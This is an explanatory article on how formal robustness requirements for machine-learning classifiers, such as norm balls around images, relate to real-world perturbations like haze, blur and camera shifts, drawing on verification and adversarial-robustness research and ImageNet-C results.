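# Linking formal robustness requirements for machine learning to real-world perturbations

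## What does a formal robustness requirement say, and what does a user need it to say?

Formal robustness requirements are mathematical statements about how a machine-learning model must behave when its input changes. A typical one takes a single input, such as a photograph, and requires the model to give the same output for every input that differs from it only slightly. Software can sometimes prove that a model meets such a requirement for infinitely many inputs at once, which testing cannot do. The people who deploy a model usually worry about real-world perturbations, such as fog, glare, a camera that has slipped a few degrees, or a customer who words a question differently. These reach the model only as changes in the numbers it receives. A proof therefore covers fog only after someone has worked out which numbers fog produces, and that takes physics, measurement and judgement.

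### The norm ball

A verification tool treats a model as a function. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) describes a neural network as a function $f:\mathbb{R}^n\to\mathbb{R}^m$, which maps a list of $n$ real numbers to a list of $m$ real numbers. An image classifier takes in pixel values and returns one score for each class (car, bus, bicycle). Its decision is the class with the highest score, written $\mathrm{class}(f(x))$. A handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard test collection, is 28 by 28 pixels, so the model receives it as a list of 784 numbers between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The set of all such lists is the input space, and most of these lists look like static when displayed as images.

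Ideally, one would prove that the classifier recognises cars, but that would require a mathematical definition of a picture of a car. Nobody has one, which is why the classifier learns the task from examples. Verification researchers therefore work with narrower properties that they can define. They study robustness most, and Albarghouthi attributes this partly to robustness being generic. It requires only the assumption that a barely altered picture should get the same answer, whatever the picture shows.

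To state it, take an original input $x_0$ and a distance $\varepsilon$ (epsilon). The norm ball around $x_0$ is the set of all inputs within that distance:

$$B_\varepsilon(x_0)=\{\,x : \|x-x_0\|\le\varepsilon\,\}$$

The model is locally robust at $x_0$ if its decision is the same everywhere in the ball:

$$\text{for every } x\in B_\varepsilon(x_0):\quad \mathrm{class}(f(x))=\mathrm{class}(f(x_0))$$

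The double bars stand for a norm, which is a rule for measuring the size of a change. A common choice for images is the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which measures the largest change to any single pixel. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, a pixel that starts at 0.5 may end anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, and every other pixel may also change by up to 0.1 in either direction, regardless of its neighbours.

*A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) fits this definition into a more general one with three separate constraints. The first specifies which changed inputs are admissible, the second how far they may lie from the original, and the third what change in behaviour counts as a failure. The paper calls the property "local" because it concerns one input, whereas a global property would cover a whole population. Proving local robustness for a thousand photographs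 therefore does not establish it for the next one. The definition also compares the model's outputs only with its output on the original input, not with the correct label, so a classifier that labels a car as a bus throughout the ball is locally robust.

A verifier takes in the network, a precondition (here, that $x$ lies in the ball) and a postcondition (that the class is unchanged). It may return a proof or a counterexample, meaning one particular array inside the ball that gets a different class. Some tools can also finish without an answer. One family of tools passes the whole set of inputs through the network at once, keeping only bounds on each intermediate value. For example, if a tiny network computes $\max(0, 2x+1)$ and the input lies between 0.4 and 0.6, then $2x+1$ lies between 1.8 and 2.2, and so does the output. A single pass therefore covers infinitely many inputs, but the bounds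 can be loose. For $x$ between 0 and 1, simple interval arithmetic gives $x - x$ a range from −1 to 1, even though the result is always 0, because it treats the two occurrences of $x$ as unrelated. When bounds are that loose, a tool can fail to prove a true property and finish without an answer.

Urban and Miné (2021), in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, call such a failure a false alarm, and a tool that can produce one incomplete. They require every formal method to be sound, meaning that whatever the tool proves must hold. They add that the proof may apply only to an idealised program, for instance one that calculates with exact real numbers when the actual computer rounds. A sound proof of local robustness is still a strong result because it covers every array in the ball, including those that no tester would think to try.

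### A requirement about haze

Suppose a manufacturer fits a forward-facing camera to a vehicle, and a classifier has to report whether there is a car ahead. The safety team writes one requirement: *recognise a car in haze down to a visibility of 100 metres*. (Visibility is, roughly, the greatest distance at which a person can make out a dark object.) Local robustness is defined in terms of an array, a norm and $\varepsilon$, not haze or visibility. An engineer could therefore prove it at $\varepsilon=0.1$ for ten thousand photographs taken on clear days without showing that the classifier meets the safety team's requirement.

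The mismatch appears even for brightness, which is much easier to formalize than haze. Albarghouthi first states a property in English: any image slightly brighter or darker than an image $c$ of a dog should still be classified as a dog. His formula for a greyscale image covers every $x$ in which each pixel lies within 0.1 of its counterpart in $c$. But a brightness control changes all the pixels together, while the formula lets each of the 784 pixels change separately. The formula is therefore stricter than the English sentence in one respect, because it includes speckled images that no brightness control could produce. It is also weaker in another, since it leaves out an image brightened evenly by 0.2. This does no harm in a textbook exercise, where Albarghouthi presents the sentence as an informal reading of the formula, but the whole safety claim for haze would rest on the same kind of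 translation.

The translation is easy for some models. In 2017 Katz and colleagues verified a neural network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions. Its inputs are physical quantities such as speeds, angles and the distance to the other aircraft. The network recommends the action with the lowest score. One property requires the score for "do nothing" to be below 1,500 when an intruder is at least 55,947 feet away and flying slowly while the aircraft itself flies fast. An air-safety expert can read that statement and dispute it. Albarghouthi observes that even here, finding the right properties takes someone who knows collision avoidance, and he is among the researchers who think specification is harder than verification. Camera images add a further difficulty because no pixel directly measures a distance or a density of haze.

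### What has to hold between the proof and the road

Software engineers worked on this problem long before anyone verified neural networks. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, separates the machine that programmers build from the environment where the customer will put it, and holds that requirements concern the environment. Pamela Zave, who developed the scheme with him, says more strongly that for requirements, the environment "is the only thing". The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a course glossary, takes its definitions from their joint 1997 paper, "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering". It defines a requirement as what the customer wishes to be true, and a domain assumption as a description of the world as it is with or without the machine. A specification is also a wish, but one that programmers can implement directly and that helps to satisfy the requirement.

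Jackson writes the relation among them as

$$E,\,S \vdash R$$

where $E$ stands for the assertions about the environment, $S$ for the specification and $R$ for the requirement. The symbol $\vdash$ means that $R$ must follow from $E$ and $S$ by deduction, with no further knowledge of the world.

Jackson's example is a lift. The customer wants the cabin to come to a floor and stop there. The control computer can only switch the motor on and off, set its direction and read a sensor at each floor. Facts about the machinery connect these actions to the cabin's position. The sensor is on while the cabin is anywhere from 8.25 inches below the floor to 0.25 inches above it, and a rising cabin travels another 8 inches after the motor stops. A program that cuts the motor when the sensor comes on will therefore leave the cabin 0.25 inches below the floor. If the brake wears until the cabin coasts for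 12 inches, the same program still meets its specification, but the cabin stops 3.75 inches too high. Jackson opens his paper with failures of this type, in which the hardware works, the software satisfies its specification and the result may still be a disaster.

The scheme carries over to the camera. Let $s$ be a scene with a car ahead, $h$ a state of the haze, and $C(s,h)$ the array that the camera produces from them. What the safety team wants from the classifier is

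$$R:\quad \mathrm{class}(f(C(s,h)))=\text{car, for every such } s \text{ and every } h \text{ with visibility of at least 100 metres.}$$

Suppose the engineer has a collection $D$ of photographs that the model correctly labels "car", and has proved local robustness at each of them. That is $S$. To get from $S$ to $R$ the engineer also needs

$$E:\quad \text{for every such } s \text{ and } h \text{ there is an } x_0 \text{ in } D \text{ with } \|C(s,h)-x_0\|\le\varepsilon.$$

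If $E$ holds, the hazy array lies in the ball around some $x_0$, so it gets the same class as $x_0$, which is "car". But $E$ is a claim about air, optics and the variety of roads, and the verifier does not check it. Only measurement could support $E$, and it could be false even if every theorem in $S$ is true.

Jackson's scheme exposes a second weakness, in the requirement itself. He imagines a customer who wants a lift to cancel a request whenever the passenger who made it gets out early. No program can do that with ordinary lift equipment, because the computer has no input that identifies individual passengers. The haze line has the same defect because it gives no distance to the car. When visibility is 100 metres, a car 300 metres away leaves practically nothing in the image for any classifier to find. The safety team has to add a distance, or a different sensor, before anyone can satisfy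 the line. It also has to settle what counts as a car. Jackson warns against assuming that an everyday noun picks out a definite class of things. His example is "flight" in an airline's software, where it is unclear whether a cancelled flight is still a flight.

### From the scene to the action

A sensor turns a scene into an array of numbers, an image classifier labels the array, and the label leads to an action. Each stage has statements that make little sense at any other. The figures below, like the earlier ones, are invented.

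| Stage | In the haze example | A statement that belongs to this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | The road, the car ahead, the air between | Visibility is at least 100 metres |
| Sensor | Lens, image chip, exposure software | The camera tilts by no more than 2 degrees |
| Array | 256 × 256 grey values, scaled from 0 to 1 | No pixel differs from the original by more than 0.1 |
| Model | A score for each class | The class is still "car" |
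| Action | Braking, warning or carrying on | The vehicle stops before it reaches the car |

Haze acts at the first stage. The camera gathers the light, adjusts its exposure and outputs 65,536 numbers, nearly all of which may differ from those it would have produced on a clear day. The norm ball applies only from the third stage and is defined without reference to what caused a change. It includes some arrays that no possible scene corresponds to and excludes some that ordinary scenes produce.

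In *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, a survey of ways to gather evidence that a learned component is safe enough to use, Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019) distinguish two domains within the input space. The operational domain contains the inputs a model may receive in its intended use, such as an image taken with a fly on the lens. The failure domain contains the inputs it may receive when something else in the system has broken, such as an image taken through a cracked lens. Haze belongs in the operational domain. They expect this domain to have far fewer dimensions than the input space, whereas an $\ell_\infty$ ball extends in every dimension of that space.

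An engineer can also define alterations to the scene itself. Dreossi and colleagues describe a line of work that uses a renderer, a program that turns an abstract description of a scene (which objects, in what positions) into an image for the model. The search for failures covers scene descriptions, and the measure of similarity compares scenes rather than pixels. An altered input counts as a failure only if it makes the whole system violate its specification. Missing a car in one frame might not matter if the vehicle still brakes in time. On a strict reading of Jackson, stopping in time was always the requirement, because requirements concern the world outside the machine, and recognition happens inside it. The system also affects its own later inputs, since, as Ashmore and colleagues note of autonomous systems in general, each action changes the environment that the sensors measure next.

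### "Contextually relevant" verification

In the same survey, Ashmore and colleagues ask that verification results be "contextually relevant", meaning that people can map the tests and proved properties to meaningful aspects of the system that will use the model. For an autonomous car, for example, they consider robustness to image contrast less meaningful than robustness to variation in the weather. A proof about contrast applies only to images, but it could support a claim about haze, which lowers contrast, once somebody had established how much contrast a given haze removes from the image of a car at a given distance.

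They write that drawing regions around a point, as norm balls do, "does little to indicate the types of real-world perturbation" that a system can tolerate, or which of them are likely to occur. They list "mapping requirements to model features", the missing step, as open challenge MV04. Among the methods they compare, the few formal ones did little to address real-world context. Those that did address it were mostly tests. DeepTest, for instance, adds synthetic fog and lens distortion to driving images and checks whether the output changes. In 2019, then, an engineer concerned with real-world changes mostly had to test samples of them, because the available proofs covered other changes.

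The lack of context also makes failures hard to repair. Ashmore and colleagues cite a testing method that sorts counterexamples by features of the scene. It can help an engineer discover, for example, that the model misses white cars driving away on forest roads, and a developer then knows which pictures to collect. A counterexample from a norm ball is an array with small changes to thousands of pixel values, and the survey lists using such counterexamples to improve the model as another open challenge, MV07.

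Their criticism of norm balls implies that a useful specification must state the kind of change, its extent, and its relevance in use. For the camera, the kind is haze, which veils a distant car more than a near one, so the perturbation set should contain arrays altered in that pattern and exclude independent speckle. The extent is a limit that the safety team can check in its own units, here 100 metres of visibility at a stated distance to the car. Converting a value of $\varepsilon$ into metres requires an account of the air and the camera. Relevance depends on where and when the vehicle will drive, which its developer sets out in an operational design domain, the conditions under which the system is intended to work. Haze of that density may occur every week on a coastal road but never in a warehouse.

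## Why does a region around an input say so little about real changes?

A norm ball around a photograph usually can't stand in for haze, glare or a tilted camera, because some of the images that these produce lie outside it and some of the images inside it no longer show the same object. This definition of robustness also ignores the direction of a change and how often it occurs, and it applies only near images already collected.

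### Harmless changes outside the ball

If every value in a colour image rises by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 (assuming none was above 0.9), a person sees the same picture, slightly brighter. Researchers usually write limits for colour images in steps of 1/255, because an ordinary image file stores each value as one of 256 levels. A common limit on the largest change to any value is 8/255. The brightening changes each value by 25.5/255, about three times that limit. It is also large in the $\ell_2$ norm, or Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, since each pixel has one each for red, green and blue, so the distance is $0.1\times\sqrt{150{,}528}\approx 38.8$.

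Movement has an even larger effect. If a vertical edge between black and white that runs the full height of the image shifts sideways by one pixel, 672 values change from one end of the scale to the other. A camera that slips slightly in its mount shifts every edge in the picture.

| Change to a 224 × 224 colour image | Largest change to any value | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|
| Add 0.1 to every value | 25.5/255 | 38.8 |
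| Move a full-height black–white edge by one pixel | 255/255 | 25.9 |
| Move each value up or down by 8/255 at random | 8/255 | 12.2 |

Only the random speckle in the last row lies inside the $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius 8/255.

*On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) reports how much a slight rotation and shift changed two thumbnails, one of a dog and one of a horse. In each image, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values changed, and the largest change was at least 0.87. People could still easily recognise both animals, but a neural network classified the dog as a cat and the horse as a truck.

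A larger $\varepsilon$ includes more real changes, but the requirement soon becomes impossible to satisfy. At $\varepsilon=0.5$ every ball contains the same uniform mid-grey image, because no value between 0 and 1 is more than 0.5 away from 0.5. To meet the requirement, a classifier that labels one photograph "car" and another "empty road" would have to give the grey image both labels. The edge shift needs $\varepsilon=1$, and a ball of that radius contains every possible image.

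The same limit applies to haze. If the dark underside of the car ahead has a value of 0.1 on a clear day and haze lightens it to 0.4, the change is three times the $\varepsilon=0.1$ at which the manufacturer's engineer proved local robustness. The hazy image therefore lies outside the ball around the clear image.

### Harmful changes inside it

Sharif and colleagues also tested the opposite assumption, that two images a small distance apart must look alike. They recruited 399 people online and asked each to label 25 small images, choosing from ten labels. One group saw unaltered images. Another saw images that an algorithm had altered to fool a neural network without misleading people. A third saw images altered by about the same amount, but designed to fool people as well.

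The researchers ran the study once for each of three norms. For the $\ell_0$ norm, which counts changed pixels, they used MNIST digits, some of which a team member edited by hand. For the other two they used CIFAR-10, which contains 32 by 32 pixel colour images in ten categories such as cats, ships and trucks. The table gives the participants' average accuracy.

| Size of the change | Unaltered | Altered to fool the network | Altered to fool people too |
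|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_0$: about 5% of pixels (digits) | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| $\ell_2$: a distance of 6 (thumbnails) | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| $\ell_\infty$: 0.1 (thumbnails) | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The last row has the same limit as the brightness shift. Adding 0.1 to every pixel value only makes a thumbnail lighter, but other patterns within that limit cut people's accuracy from 91% to 36%.

People's accuracy can fall because an altered image now shows something else, or because it no longer shows anything clearly. Participants remained confident about the edited digits, which suggests that they saw a different digit, but they were much less sure of the altered thumbnails. The study covered only tiny images, and Sharif and colleagues accept that lower limits on the size of the changes might make it impossible to fool people.

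Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, used a stricter test, in which an alteration succeeded only if at least 70% of the people who labelled the altered digit gave it the same new label. Their program took an MNIST digit, found the closest digit of another class (after small rotations and shifts), and used the difference between the two to alter the original. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, in an image editor that limited how much each pixel could change. When each pixel could change by up to 0.4, the program succeeded with 37% of its digits and the researcher with 88%. At a limit of 0.3, the figures were 21% and 26%.

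Tramèr and colleagues then tested the altered digits on a network with a formal guarantee. Zhang and colleagues had proved in 2019 that this network gives the correct label throughout the ball of radius 0.4 for at least 87% of MNIST test digits. The network kept the original label for 96% of the program's 100 altered digits, but agreed with the human labellers on only 63% of them. On the hand-altered digits, it agreed with them 12% of the time. Tramèr and colleagues accept that the proof is mathematically correct. It guarantees the original digit's label, which people no longer considered right for many of the altered digits.

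When changes of up to 0.3 led people to relabel a digit, an undefended network gave the same new label 33% of the time, whereas a network trained to resist changes of that size never did. MNIST makes such over-robust networks possible because its digits are centred, straightened and nearly black and white. A network can get good test results from clues that survive large changes but have little to do with a digit's shape. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good predictor of whether an MNIST digit is an 8.

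A radius of 0.4 is extreme, more than ten times the 8/255 common for colour images. Tramèr and colleagues used MNIST because it was then the only image task on which anyone had achieved strong robustness. For photographs, they give examples instead of an experiment. In one ImageNet photograph, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple gives a Euclidean distance of 19, and random noise of the same size is imperceptible. Brightening a 224 by 224 image by 0.1 gives twice that distance.

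They also explain why no choice of $\varepsilon$ solves the problem. Call a measure of distance aligned with human judgement if every image with the same label as $x$ lies closer to $x$ than any image with a different label. Pixel norms are not aligned, as the goldfinch example shows. Let $\varepsilon^*$ be the distance from $x$ to the nearest image that shows something else. When the measure is misaligned at $x$, some image of the original object lies further away than $\varepsilon^*$. A ball smaller than $\varepsilon^*$ leaves out that image, while a larger ball contains an image of something else, which a model that is robust throughout the ball misclassifies. An aligned measure would avoid this dilemma, but constructing one is as hard as the recognition task itself, because anyone who had one could classify images perfectly by finding the nearest labelled example.

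For the vehicle's camera, the danger is greatest with a distant car in haze, because haze reduces the contrast between the car and the road behind it. If no pixel of the car differs from its background by more than 0.08, painting the car out changes no pixel by more than 0.08, so the picture of the empty road lies inside the ball of radius 0.1 around the picture of the car. If the classifier labels the picture of the car correctly and is proved locally robust throughout that ball, then it also reports a car in the picture of the empty road.

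### Direction

A norm measures the size of a change to an input, but not whether the change alters the input's correct class. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Image Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) shows a photograph of a rose hip altered in four ways, each with a largest change of 240/255. Noise, motion blur and a change in colour saturation all leave a rose hip in the picture, while the fourth alteration turns the rose hip into a different class of object.

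They replace the norm with a score called projected displacement. A direction is unsafe at $x$ if moving far enough along it changes the true label. Let $u$ be such a direction, written as a vector of length 1, and let $g(x,u)$ be the distance one can travel along $u$ before the label changes. The score of a change $\delta$ is

$$d(x,\delta)=\sup_{u\ \text{unsafe at}\ x}\ \frac{\max(\langle\delta,u\rangle,\,0)}{g(x,u)}$$

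Here $\langle\delta,u\rangle$ measures how far $\delta$ goes in the direction $u$, and "sup" means, roughly, the largest value over all unsafe directions. Suppose there were only one unsafe direction and the label changed after 4 units. A change of 2 units in that direction would score 0.5. A change at right angles to it, or directly away from it, would score 0 whatever its size. Any change that really alters the label scores more than 1, because its own direction is unsafe and it has gone past the point where the label changes. A perfect classifier is therefore stable under every change that scores 1 or less, but it may not be stable under every change within a norm ball of fixed radius.

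Nobody can compute this score exactly, because $g$ depends on the true boundaries between classes. Muthukumar and colleagues estimate it from training images. They choose 50 representative images of every other class, treat the direction from $x$ to each one as unsafe, and assume the label changes halfway along it. For the rose hip, the estimated scores were 0.38 for saturation, 0.82 for noise, 1.30 for motion blur and 3.16 for the alteration that changed the class. The harmful change has the highest score, but a cut-off of 1 would also exclude the harmless blur.

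The researchers ran a larger test on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, applying 30 types of simulated corruption, including fog, blur and compression, at five strengths each. For harmful changes, they used the difference between two photographs of different classes. Many of the corruptions were as large in the $\ell_\infty$ norm as the harmful changes, so no radius could include those corruptions and exclude the harmful changes. Projected displacement and DreamSim, a similarity measure tuned on human judgements, each allowed a cut-off that included most corruptions and excluded harmful changes. The strongest weather corruptions scored high on projected displacement, which the researchers attribute to the loss of most of the useful signal. A perturbation set with a cut-off of 1 could therefore leave out heavy fog, even if the safety team had promised to handle it.

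Replacing one whole photograph with another is also easier to detect as a harmful change than painting out a distant car. Suppose the car covers 120 pixels of the camera's grey image and differs from the road by 0.3 at each of them. Removing it is a change of Euclidean length $0.3\times\sqrt{120}\approx3.3$. If every representative image without a car is at least 60 away, the estimated $g$ is at least 30, and the score cannot exceed 3.3/30 = 0.11. The exact score would be above 1. The estimate can thus rate the loss of a small object as nearly harmless even when that object is the one that matters.

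The choice of permitted changes also affects which model looks more robust. Muthukumar and colleagues attacked six ImageNet classifiers from a public leaderboard of robust models. With any change of up to 16/255 allowed, the best classifier was still correct on 25% of images and the worst on 4%. When the changes also needed a low projected displacement, their accuracy rose to 32% and 17%, and the previously worst model overtook another. Some increase was inevitable because the second rule allows fewer changes. The researchers also adapted a standard attack instead of designing one for the new rule, and they note that purpose-built attacks often find more failures.

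Verification researchers can distinguish directions more modestly by giving each input value its own interval. A norm ball can grow only until it touches the nearest decision boundary, where the model's answer changes, even if there is room in other directions. *Maximal Robust Neural Network Specifications via Oracle-guided Numerical Optimization* (Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen, 2023) presents MaRVeL, a program that widens the intervals step by step. At each step, a verifier finds the inputs closest to failure, which determine where MaRVeL expands the intervals next. The resulting regions had an average diameter 5.1 times that of regions from earlier methods with separate intervals, but MaRVeL took 19.9 times as long to run.

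These intervals describe what a particular network tolerates, so someone still has to compare them with the changes that haze causes. It helps that an interval can allow a dark pixel to lighten without allowing it to darken, but a region that includes a hazy image still includes countless speckled ones.

### Likelihood

A check of local robustness would pass a classifier for the camera that misses every car at dusk, as long as it has no failures inside the ball. The same check would fail a classifier whose only failure inside the ball is on a single speckled array that no camera will produce in the lifetime of the vehicle.

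The share of the ball's volume that a failure occupies does not indicate how likely the failure is in practice either. When the light changes, all the pixels in a real camera image get brighter or darker together. But if an array is drawn at random from the ball around a mid-grey image of 784 pixels, so that each pixel is equally likely to go up or down, the chance that they all move in the same direction is $2^{-783}$, less than 1 in $10^{235}$.

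Robust accuracy, such as the 87% reported for Zhang's network, is the percentage of original images for which no change within the ball causes an error, not the percentage of changes that the model handles correctly. To estimate how often the camera will miss a car, the developer also needs an operational profile, which gives the probabilities of the different conditions in use.

### New images

The vehicle will meet images that are not in the engineer's collection, and the balls around the collected images may not cover them, even if the collection is large. In experiments, *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2023) found the verified regions too small to include images from the test set. In *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024) call the usual practice "data as specification" and also consider it too restrictive for verifying unseen data.

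Sharp edges move by a pixel or more between two frames of a video from a moving car, so by the edge-shift arithmetic, even the next frame will usually lie outside a ball of radius 8/255 around the last. Collecting more images increases coverage very slowly. An $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius 0.1 covers a range of 0.2 for each pixel, so 5 balls cover all the values of one pixel, 25 cover two pixels, and an MNIST-sized image needs $5^{784}$, or about $10^{548}$. Most of those balls would contain only static, which doesn't need covering. Road scenes occupy a far smaller part of the input space, but they still vary in position, lighting, background and traffic all at once. The assumption $E$ in the haze argument, that every hazy image lies near some photograph in the collection, is therefore almost certainly false for any collection a manufacturer could assemble.

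*Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* proposes defining regions by neural activation patterns, meaning which of the network's internal units are on or off, so a region need not surround a particular image. This addresses coverage, but an activation pattern has no obvious connection to visibility or roads. Someone would still have to show that images of cars in haze produce the pattern.

### What norm balls are good for

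Norm balls remain in use partly because they are precise. The original image, the norm and $\varepsilon$ determine exactly which arrays belong to the ball, and a computer can check an array with one subtraction per value. No comparable test exists for whether an array is still a picture of a car. An $\ell_\infty$ ball is also a list of intervals, which most verifiers accept directly. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen point out that finding the largest robust ball means searching over a single number, $\varepsilon$, which is raised or lowered depending on the verifier's result. With separate intervals, the search would cover two numbers for every input value.

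The choice of the $\ell_\infty$ norm also has some justification. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) calls it reasonable but arbitrary, and traces it to the limited precision of digital sensors, which cannot register very small differences. With 256 levels, that argument covers changes of about 1/255, so it does not justify a limit of 8/255. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, gives a different argument for MNIST. He found pairs of digits from different classes that were closer together than a digit and a noisy copy of it, as measured by the $\ell_0$, $\ell_1$ (the sum of the sizes of all the changes) and $\ell_2$ norms. Some of those pairs differed by nearly the full range at some pixel, so a small $\ell_\infty$ ball around one digit excludes the other.

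Norm balls are still a standard test case. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the $\ell_\infty$ ball around an image as its worked example and tests its method on 500 problems from MNIST and CIFAR-10. When a verifier's bounds are too loose to settle a problem, it can split the problem in two, according to whether a chosen unit in the network is on or off, and try each half again. The paper's method skips splits that are unlikely to settle anything. The faster of its two versions reduced average running time by 17% to 30% compared with a leading verifier. On one MNIST network with 1,024 units, it settled 53 of 100 problems within the limit of 1,000 seconds each. These checks are easy to specify, but completing them can take a lot of computation, even for small networks.

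Norm balls are most directly relevant to security, where an attacker may use an adversarial example, an input designed to make a model err. An attacker who can edit individual pixels but must avoid notice will look for the kind of speckle that weather never produces, so its rarity in nature gives no protection. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, ask how often real attackers face those restrictions. They conclude that most defence papers up to then had studied "toy games" with no connection to a specific security concern.

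Gilmer and colleagues describe several less restricted attackers. Some can change an input freely as long as its content survives. Others can supply any input that would not arouse a person's suspicion, and some can supply any input at all. People who illegally stream a pay-per-view boxing match, for example, crop the picture or film a television screen to get past software that recognises the broadcast, and their viewers do not mind. Such changes fall far outside a small norm ball. Gilmer and colleagues ask researchers who study a set of restrictions for security reasons to give at least one realistic case in which an attacker would face them. For the vehicle, that would mean explaining why someone with access to the camera's output would limit changes to 8/255 when they could replace the whole image.

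Their analysis also distinguishes attackers from weather. A process that alters inputs independently of the defender's model produces a fixed distribution, which the defender can sample and train on. Haze is such a process because it does not respond to the classifier's weaknesses. The haze requirement therefore does not call for a guarantee against every possible pattern of speckle.

Norm balls can also be justified without an attacker. If $\varepsilon$ is small enough that every image in the ball shows the same object, a correct classifier must give the same label throughout. Local robustness is then a minimal condition for correctness, and any counterexample is an error. People have to confirm that the label is constant, and the experiments with thumbnails show that a limit of 0.1 can already be too large. Training a model to meet the condition may also do harm. Tramèr and colleagues found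 that even networks trained to resist changes of less than 0.1 on MNIST did worse than an undefended network on digits whose true label had changed.

It is harder to say how much such a fault matters on the road. An error on an array that no camera could produce does no harm by itself, but it may come from a weakness that also affects real images. If so, models with fewer errors inside the ball should also cope better with fog and blur, which researchers can measure.

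## Does norm-ball robustness or simulated damage predict performance in the world?

In experiments, training a network to resist small changes inside a norm ball improves its performance on some simulated corruptions, such as noise, but worsens it on simulated fog. Other experiments compare simulated corruptions with photographs taken in the world. In these, simulated fog is a poor guide to how a network performs in real fog, but simulated snow is a fairly good guide to real snow.

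### ImageNet-C

Most of this research uses ImageNet-C or collections modelled on it. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, created it by running image-editing programs over the validation photographs of ImageNet, which shows objects of 1,000 classes. They chose 15 types of corruption in four categories:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
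- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each of the 15 types of corruption has five levels of severity, so every photograph has 75 corrupted versions. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on these images, because the benchmark is meant to measure a model's performance on corruptions it was not trained on.

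Local robustness concerns the worst change in a set, whereas corruption robustness is an average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[\,\Pr\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\,\big]$$

Here $c$ is a corruption drawn from the collection $C$, and $y$ is the correct label of the image $x$. The average can be high even when a model fails completely on one corruption. For example, a model that got every foggy image wrong and every other image right would score 14/15, or 93%.

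Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divided a model's errors on each type by those of AlexNet, an older network. On this scale AlexNet scored 100 and ResNet-50, a later network, scored 76.7. But ResNet-50 also made fewer errors on undamaged photographs (23.9%, against 43.5% for AlexNet). When Hendrycks and Dietterich measured only the additional errors that corruption caused, robustness had, if anything, declined from AlexNet to the ResNets.

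The weather in ImageNet-C is artificial. The fog comes from the diamond-square algorithm, which generates a new random cloud-like pattern for each image. Its five severity levels are program settings that do not correspond to visibility in metres or guarantee that the object remains recognisable. *SwordBench* (2026), which uses ImageNet-C to test ways of adjusting a model's internal representations, leaves out severity 5 because the damage often obscures the object. A wrong answer at that level may not indicate a weakness in the model, and only a test with people could establish the severity at which the object becomes unrecognisable.

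### From the norm ball to corruptions

Adversarial training is the usual way to make a network more robust inside a norm ball. At each step, it searches the ball around a training image for a change that increases the network's error, then adjusts the network to classify the altered image correctly. This usually enlarges the region where the network's decision is stable, but proves nothing about that region.

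Adversarial training can improve accuracy on common corruptions, but the gain depends on the radius $\varepsilon$. Many researchers had believed that it didn't help, or even did harm. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, point out that earlier studies took ready-made robust models without adjusting the radius. The three researchers trained ResNet-18, a small network, at many radii and tested each version on corrupted CIFAR-10 thumbnails. Average accuracy was 74.6% without adversarial training, 82.7% with an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 1/255, and 73.8% at the commonly used 8/255.

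The $\ell_2$ norm gave a similar pattern, with the best average at a radius of 0.1. A change of that size, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a thumbnail, moves each value by less than half a level on a 256-level scale. Simulated fog moves a thumbnail by an average $\ell_2$ distance of 2.8 at the lowest severity and 10.2 at the highest. Training against tiny changes affected how the network responded to much larger ones, but the effect depended heavily on the corruption.

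| Corruption of CIFAR-10 | No adversarial training | $\varepsilon=0.1$ | $\varepsilon=0.5$ | $\varepsilon=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 47.1% | 83.4% | 83.8% | 78.4% |
| JPEG compression | 79.3% | 90.2% | 86.7% | 81.5% |
| Fog | 88.5% | 77.5% | 61.5% | 54.1% |
| Contrast | 76.4% | 63.5% | 50.5% | 44.0% |
| Average of all 15 | 74.6% | 83.4% | 79.4% | 73.7% |

Accuracy in fog fell with every increase in the radius that Kireev and colleagues tried, starting with the smallest (0.01). A plausible reason is that adversarial training teaches a network to disregard small differences between pixel values, and fog makes the differences between an object and its background small. AdvProp, a version of adversarial training that keeps separate normalisation statistics for ordinary and altered images, almost avoided this loss. It scored 88.2% in fog, close to the ordinary network's score,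 but still lost almost eight points on contrast.

The gains also nearly disappeared on larger images. On 100 classes of ImageNet, adversarial training at the best radius raised average accuracy under corruption from 47.5% to 48.4%. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), which describes an earlier form of ImageNet-C, had already warned that results on 32 by 32 images do not predict results on larger ones. AugMix, which trains on blends of edited copies of each image, reached 52.3% on the same 100 classes without adversarial training.

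Kireev and colleagues chose each radius by its results on the test corruptions, which could have made the method look better than it is. When they used four other corruptions instead, they got the same radius in all but one case, and accuracy in that case did not change. A larger network also showed a similar gain on thumbnails. The averages therefore look sound for CIFAR-10, but they concern training rather than proof. A manufacturer that selected the network a verifier could prove locally robust at the largest radius might well choose one that performs unusually badly in fog.

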